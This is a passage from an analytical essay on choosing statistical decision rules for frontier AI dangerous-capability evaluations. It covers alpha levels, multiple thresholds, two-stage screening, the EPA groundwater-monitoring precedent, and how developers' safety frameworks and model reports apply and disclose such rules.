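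Maier and Lakens recommend choosing alpha to minimize the combined rate of false alarms and misses, or to balance the two. In the running example, with equal costs and even prior odds, both methods give an alpha of about 11% and 89% power. Their software, *Justifying Alpha Levels for Hypothesis Tests*, also lets the user enter how likely the effect was before the test.

### When the number of checks does matter

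Losses may not add up across thresholds if the team that builds safeguards can handle only so many alarms. The cost-based cutoff leads to an average of 2.9 alarms per release across the eight thresholds. If the team can handle only two, the developer should choose the thresholds where a crossing is most probable, assuming they are equally dangerous. To average two alarms per release, it would have to raise the cutoff from 0.55 to 0.94, which gives an alpha of 17% and 94% power. With 16 thresholds and the same team, the cutoff would be 1.645, which brings back an alpha of 5% and 80% power. In this case the extra thresholds justify stricter tests, though the developer could expand the safeguards team instead.

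Staff can also lose trust in alarms as they become more frequent. With the cost-based cutoff, 73% of alarms are false. If staff act on only half of the alarms, whether true or false, the developer fails to respond to 51% of real crossings, about as many as with Bonferroni. If staff act on every alarm under the 5% rule but ignore more than about 14% of those under the cost-based cutoff, the 5% rule has the lower expected cost.

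The number of alarms staff would ignore is a guess. The share of alarms that are false is the same whether the developer makes six checks a year or 48, but the number of false alarms rises from about 1.6 to 12.5 a year. Adding checks would therefore reduce staff's trust in alarms if they tire of frequent ones, but not if they judge alarms by how often they turn out to be right.

The third case is a single decision about the whole release, such as whether to delay it. Suppose that after testing there is a 1% chance of a crossing at each of the eight thresholds, and that a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A delay is then justified when the chance of a crossing exceeds about 2%, so no single threshold justifies one. But the chance that the model has crossed at least one threshold is 7.7% if the crossings are independent, so the developer should delay. Having more thresholds therefore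 reduces the evidence needed at each one, whereas a Bonferroni correction would increase it.

That conclusion would change if delaying the release cost far more than adding safeguards in one domain. If an unnecessary delay cost eight times as much as unnecessary safeguards, and the cost of a miss stayed the same, the developer should delay only when the chance that the model had crossed a threshold exceeded 14%.

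### Who sets the costs and the prior

The rule that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm needs two numbers that nobody can measure well. The table shows the best alpha for a range of values of each, with power in brackets.

| Prior chance of crossing | Miss costs 10 times as much | Miss costs 50 times as much | Miss costs 500 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% (63%) | 6.5% (83%) | 28% (97%) |
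| 3% | 4.3% (78%) | 14% (92%) | 44% (99%) |
| 10% | 11% (90%) | 29% (97%) | 65% (99.8%) |

The 10% prior is probably too high for a typical check. At that rate the developer would expect 4.8 crossings a year and would cross all eight thresholds within two years. One or two new crossings a year would mean a prior of around 3%. Using a 5% level would then imply that a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and using the Bonferroni level would imply that it is 1.4 times as bad. So a developer that thinks crossings are rare can defend something close to the usual 5% level even if it considers a miss much worse than a false alarm.

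Other assumptions can reverse the answer. Viviano and colleagues cite a 2012 calculation by Tetenov in which testing at the 5% level implies giving false positives 102 times as much weight as missed effects, and testing at the 1% level implies 970 times as much. Tetenov's decision-maker has no prior and tries to limit the worst possible loss over all effect sizes, whereas the running example has a prior and considers only one size of crossing. An implied cost ratio is therefore useful for checking a developer's existing rule, but a poor way to find out what the developer values.

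In a blog post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman explains that Bayesian results are reliable on average if the prior matches the real distribution of effects, and generally go wrong if it doesn't. Developers don't have a long record of past threshold crossings from which to estimate that distribution.

Commercial pressure affects how a company weighs misses against false alarms. The company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through delays and lost sales, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed crossing. Suppose a miss does society 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the company counts only a tenth of the harm from a miss. If the prior probability of a crossing is 10%, the best alpha for the company is 7%, close to the conventional 5%, and it misses 16% of crossings instead of the 3% it would miss if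 it counted all the harm.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) treats drug approval as a game for similar reasons. The company and the regulator benefit differently when a drug succeeds, so the regulator designs the rules with the company's response in mind. It can, for example, pay part of the cost of the trials. In AI, public money for larger tests would reduce both misses and false alarms, however the company weighed one against the other.

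Who should choose the numbers is a political question as well as a statistical one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on the probability and severity of harm, which regulators already set in other industries. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits for AI. Setting them means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

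An explicit limit can also prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, because a company has to commit to a number in advance. But Koessler and colleagues warn that such a limit may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. If a regulator fixed the cost ratio at 50, a developer could still argue that its prior was 1% instead of 10%, which would lower the best alpha from 29% to 6.5%.

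Outsiders could compare a developer's priors with how often its models later turned out to have crossed a threshold. If the developer put the chance of a crossing at 1% for each check and found three crossings in its first 48 checks, it would need to explain why its prior was so low. But a developer with weak tests would find few crossings, so its prior would seem right even if it was too low.

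## Confirming alarms and reporting the rule

A developer that counts a miss as 50 times worse than a false alarm ends up with an alpha of about 0.29, and at that level most of its alarms are false. This is acceptable if the developer uses the first score only to choose which thresholds to test further. It would run a small, sensitive test on every threshold, then a larger test on the thresholds flagged by the first.

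### Screening first, then a larger test

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its usual 38 tasks for each of the eight thresholds and flags every threshold that the model's score exceeds by more than 0.55 standard errors. If the model is just below all eight, the developer flags 2.3 of them on average. For each flagged threshold, it then runs 152 new tasks, four times as many, and raises an alarm only if the score on the new tasks passes the ordinary 5% cutoff.

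A false alarm now requires two lucky scores in a row. This has a probability of 0.29 × 0.05, or about 1.5%, at each threshold and about 11% per release, compared with 34% per release when each threshold gets a single 38-task test at the 5% level. The second test misses very few real crossings because it has four times as many tasks, which halves the standard error. A crossing of 2.49 standard errors on the small test is therefore 4.97 on the large one. The screen detects 97% of crossings, so the whole procedure also has about 97% power.

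The screen takes 304 tasks per release and the second tests take another 354 on average, for a total of 658. Running the large test on all eight thresholds would take 1,216 tasks and raise power to 99.7% at the same false alarm rate. By screening first, the developer saves almost half of the tasks and gives up less than three percentage points of power. If it spread the 658 tasks evenly over the eight thresholds in a single round, power would be about 93%. The saving shrinks as models improve, and a model that has crossed three thresholds and is just below the other five takes about 970 tasks on average.

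Over six releases the developer can still expect 0.7 false alarms, with about a 50% chance of at least one. Confirming alarms at the 0.75% level instead of 5% reduces the chance of any false alarm in a year to 10%. Power stays at about 97% because the confirmation test is large, whereas the same correction would badly weaken a 38-task test.

The second test needs new tasks. If the developer added the 152 results to the original 38 and applied the 5% cutoff to the total, the luck that caused the flag would count again, and the chance of a false alarm per release would be about 23% instead of 11%.

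### Flaws that both stages share

New tasks of the same kind protect only against chance errors. Suppose the tests overstate a model's ability by 8 percentage points, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data. That is one standard error on the small test and two on the large one. A model just below the threshold would then pass both stages 43% of the time instead of 1.5%, and the larger test would make the false alarm look well supported.

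Blind spots, by contrast, raise the miss rate. If the tests detect nothing in 15% of real crossings, the miss rate is about 17% instead of 3%, and the second stage cannot help, because the developer runs it only on thresholds that the first stage flagged. A better second stage would therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as an exercise with people after an automated exam. The developer could also check the first stage by running the second on one randomly chosen threshold that the first had cleared.

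Deadlines can also undermine the design. If the developer hasn't finished half of its second tests by launch day and treats those thresholds as not crossed, power drops from 97% to 49%, about what a Bonferroni correction gives on the small test. The developer can avoid this loss by treating a flagged threshold as crossed until the second test is finished, much as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra before reaching a firm conclusion about its hacking ability. For a model just below all eight thresholds, this would mean temporary safeguards at two or three of them. It also gives the developer a reason to finish the tests quickly.

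### Planned retests in groundwater monitoring

The closest worked precedent is groundwater monitoring. US rules require the owners of landfills and hazardous waste sites to test the groundwater around them for leaks. According to ASTM (2017), a standards organization, owners typically analyze the results every three or six months for 10 to 50 or more chemicals at each of 5 to 100 or more wells. One round can involve hundreds of comparisons, sometimes over a thousand.

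The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published guidance on this problem in March 2009. It is advice, with no legal force. A four-page summary, *Statistical Analysis of Groundwater Monitoring Data at RCRA Facilities* (2009), explains that operators should limit false alarms over many tests and still be able to detect a real leak. (RCRA is the main US law on solid and hazardous waste.) EPA therefore recommends two targets:

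- **A limit on false alarms.** The chance of any false alarm at the whole site should be about 10% a year. A site that tests 5 chemicals at 10 wells twice a year runs 100 tests, so each gets about 0.1%.
- **A minimum power.** Each test should have at least a 55–60% chance per year of detecting an increase of three standard deviations above the normal level, and 80–85% for an increase of four.

Together, the two targets prevent an operator from avoiding false alarms by using tests too weak to detect a leak. EPA measures power for the hardest case, in which one chemical has leaked at one well and everything else is clean. Some older federal rules set a minimum false alarm rate of 1% per test for certain methods, because regulators worried that stricter tests would miss real contamination.

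Large sites struggle to meet both targets. With 40 chemicals at 20 wells tested twice a year, each of the 1,600 tests would be allowed a false-positive rate of only 0.00625%. EPA first suggests formally testing fewer chemicals. Chemicals from one leak usually turn up together, so 10 to 15 reliable indicators may be enough. Operators should keep collecting data on the rest and review the list every few years. An AI developer could likewise base its verdict on one or two evaluations per threshold and publish the others as background.

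The second suggestion is to plan retests, as EPA describes in *Part III. Detection Monitoring Tests* (2009). Under a "1-of-3" plan, the operator takes a second sample only if the first exceeds the limit, and a third only if the second does too. The site fails only if all three exceed the limit. The operator chooses the plan before collecting data and sets a lower limit to allow for the retests. The hypothetical developer also reran high scores until one came in low, but without planning the reruns or lowering the limit to allow for them, and so missed 49% of crossings.

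The table applies this idea to the running example. In every plan, the chance of any false alarm is 10% a year over 48 checks, and every retest uses 38 new tasks. The last row shows the screen followed by the 152-task test.

| Plan | Cutoff in standard errors | Power | Average tasks per release if nothing is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retest | 2.85 | 36% | 304 |
| Up to 1 retest | 1.68 | 63% | 318 |
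| Up to 2 retests | 1.13 | 76% | 349 |
| Up to 3 retests | 0.78 | 83% | 387 |
| Screen, then larger test | 0.55, then 2.43 | 97% | 658 |

Even one planned retest raises power from 36% to 63% and adds only about 5% more testing. But under the plan with three retests, a site can pass on one low result after three high ones. EPA also offers a plan in which a site with a high first sample passes only if at least two of three retests are low.

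EPA warns that the errors can be related in two ways. First, samples taken too close together may repeat the same fluke, so operators have to space them out and can fit only about three retests into half a year. Second, all the tests may share one baseline. If the baseline measurements of clean water happen to be low, the limit is too low for every later sample, and with fewer than about 50 baseline measurements the real false alarm rate can be well above 10%. AI cutoffs often rest on small baselines too, such as the 57 people who took Anthropic's RNA design test or the 14 experts OpenAI surveyed, and an error in the baseline affects every release judged by the same cutoff.

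Retests would have confirmed a false alarm at one coastal landfill that EPA describes. Specific conductance, which rises with dissolved salt, was significantly higher at every downstream well than at the one upstream. Investigators first blamed the waste, but a different kind of study showed that tides were pushing seawater into a nearby river, from which it apparently seeped into the downstream wells.

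The 10% target itself doesn't carry over to AI. Site operators can measure clean water, but developers have no agreed example of a model just below a threshold. A confirmed increase at a waste site leads first to closer monitoring, with cleanup only if later tests show that a standard has been exceeded, so a false alarm there may do less harm than one that delays a model. Missing a leak is also less disastrous than missing a model that has crossed a biology threshold.

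### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already separates early warnings from conclusions about a model's capabilities. It calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels, and sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. An alert threshold therefore works as a screening cutoff with a margin for future progress, and it can draw on expert opinion as well as scores. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards.

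In April 2026 the company also added tracked capability levels, which mark significant risks at a lower level of ability than the critical levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, and AI research and misalignment. Unlike an alert threshold, which only starts an investigation, a tracked level is a capability threshold with its own safeguard requirements, so it adds to the number of checks.

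The company runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and repeats it for a later version only if that version has new abilities or a material performance gain that could undermine the earlier safety judgement. This keeps the number of checks down, but deciding whether to repeat the assessment is itself a test that can miss such a change.

After an alert, Google DeepMind may change the alert threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when the old threshold was badly placed, but raising it makes the next alarm less likely. In the running example, raising the screening cutoff from 0.55 to 1.645 would cut the screen's power from 97% to 80%.

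Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) shows how these rules worked in practice. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its safeguards in place. Failing all 13 is reassuring, although a model able to solve 20% of such challenges would still fail all 13 about one time in twenty.

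The history for weapons of mass destruction is harder to follow. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, though later analysis found that it had not. The company then revised its framework in a way it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than earlier models on one set of biology benchmarks. It showed no significant change on a virology test. As far as an outsider can tell, the alert disappeared mainly because the rule changed. Applying both rules to both models would have settled the question. The company kept its safeguards as a precaution.

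It also has a third verdict, "cannot rule out", which is a reason to add safeguards. A rule-out test works the same way, and the verdict would suit any threshold awaiting a second test.

The company ran its full weapons tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final one, which it judged to be not materially more capable. It also retired several cybersecurity tests because they added little to its main benchmark. Both choices reduce the number of tests and are easier to defend when a company makes them before it sees the results.

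### Fixing the rule in advance

Two-stage testing gives a developer more decisions to make, and each of them could change a verdict if it came after the scores. The hypothetical developer could write its rule like this:

- **Family.** All eight thresholds at all six releases count together, with a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm in the year. Adding a threshold means recalculating the cutoffs before the next release.
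- **Cutoffs.** If a model at the threshold would pass half of the tasks, 21 passes out of 38 flag it, and 92 out of 152 confirm the crossing.
- **Number of runs.** The model attempts each task once. A run that fails because of a software fault, as shown by its logs, is repeated whether the score was high or low.
- **Snapshot.** The verdict uses the version intended for release. If an earlier snapshot is flagged, the release version must also take the second test. Any further training after the test starts the check again.
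- **Combining rule.** If a threshold has several evaluations, the developer averages them. It also decides beforehand whether a refusal counts as a pass.
- **Response.** Safeguards for a flagged threshold apply at once and stay until the second test is complete. The rule names who runs that test and who can lift the safeguards.

The developer should then test the rule on saved results from past models, counting how often it would have raised a false alarm for models that everyone agrees were below a threshold. If the developer sets the cutoffs with older results, it should test them on newer ones, since a rule nearly always looks good on the data used to design it. This test can expose a badly placed cutoff but cannot verify a very low error rate. No false alarms in 48 past checks would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6% per check.

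Missed crossings are harder to study, because few thresholds have a confirmed crossing. Where one exists, the developer can find the first release at which its rule would have raised an alarm and compare that release's date with the date it acted. It can also simulate crossings. EPA suggests estimating power by generating random data at several levels of contamination and counting the detections. A developer could take an old model's results, change failures to passes at random until the pass rate reaches 70%, and see how often the rule raises an alarm. This would check the arithmetic, but it would not show whether the tasks measure the dangerous skill.

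### Departures between one system card and the next

Even a careful developer has to change its tests as models become too capable for them. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes several such changes, with enough explanation to judge each one.

The most important case concerns manipulation, where Anthropic considered a score inconclusive even though it fell in the range for Tier 2, the higher threshold. The version of the model without safeguards scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated influence campaigns, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic cited the test's apparent ceiling and noted that its targets were simulated users, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their changed beliefs.

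Anthropic was right to publish the scores and its reasons. But it knew before the test that the targets were simulated, so that objection would have applied to any high score, and a test whose high scores are all inconclusive cannot detect a crossing. A score near the test's ceiling is also no evidence that the model is below the threshold. It would have been better to state in advance that a score in this range leads to a second test with human participants, and to treat Tier 2 as crossed until then. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and says it continues to improve its safeguards, but the card gives no date for the new test.

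Anthropic also rebuilt the virology exam so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version and lower on the new one. Publishing both pairs of scores was good practice, since readers can see that the rebuild moved scores by three or four percentage points. The rebuild didn't change any verdict, because both models scored far above the cutoff of 0.221. If a score had been close to the cutoff, choosing between the versions afterward would have amounted to a second look.

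Anthropic handled its RNA design test best. It found that two new measures, the accuracy of predictions for the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all designs, separated recent models more clearly than the old measures did. It reported the new measures but kept cutoffs only on the old ones, partly because the human participants had worked toward those. It used the new measures only for a qualitative picture, so they added no chances of a formal alarm, although they could still influence a verdict reached by judgement. Measures chosen because they highlight differences between models might also show nothing about how close a model is to a threshold.

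The company also reported the result of the DNA screening test that it plans to drop. When it enlarged CoBench, its internal research test, it warned that the new scores were not comparable with those in its August risk report and showed earlier models' scores on the larger set. Such overlap lets readers distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test.

### What model reports leave out

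Outsiders can check whether a developer followed its rule only if the developer publishes enough of that rule. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time, and all three came out before the standard existed.

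Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one of the reports, and eight were met fully. But even the best-documented test in the Claude report met only 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other's reporting practices. On the virology exam, for instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no intervals.

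No report met the other seven criteria. None gave full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. STREAM also asks whether a developer registered those conditions before testing. Without conditions registered in advance, a reader cannot tell whether the developer tested a prediction or fitted the conclusion to the scores afterward.

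The choice of question format can also hide a real change. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology exam with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the exam's makers required models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. A developer who screened models with the easier format would have seen no reason to examine o3 more closely.

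The comparison measures how much companies disclose, and a well-documented test can still be poor. Scoring also took judgement, so two analysts rated most tests separately, all three authors then settled the differences, and the companies could object.

Some details are too sensitive to publish because they could help an attacker or let test questions leak into training data. For these, Reed and colleagues accepted an outside party's statement that the information existed. A developer could handle its decision rule the same way, by giving the cutoffs and planned responses to an outside evaluator before testing begins and having the evaluator report any departure afterward.
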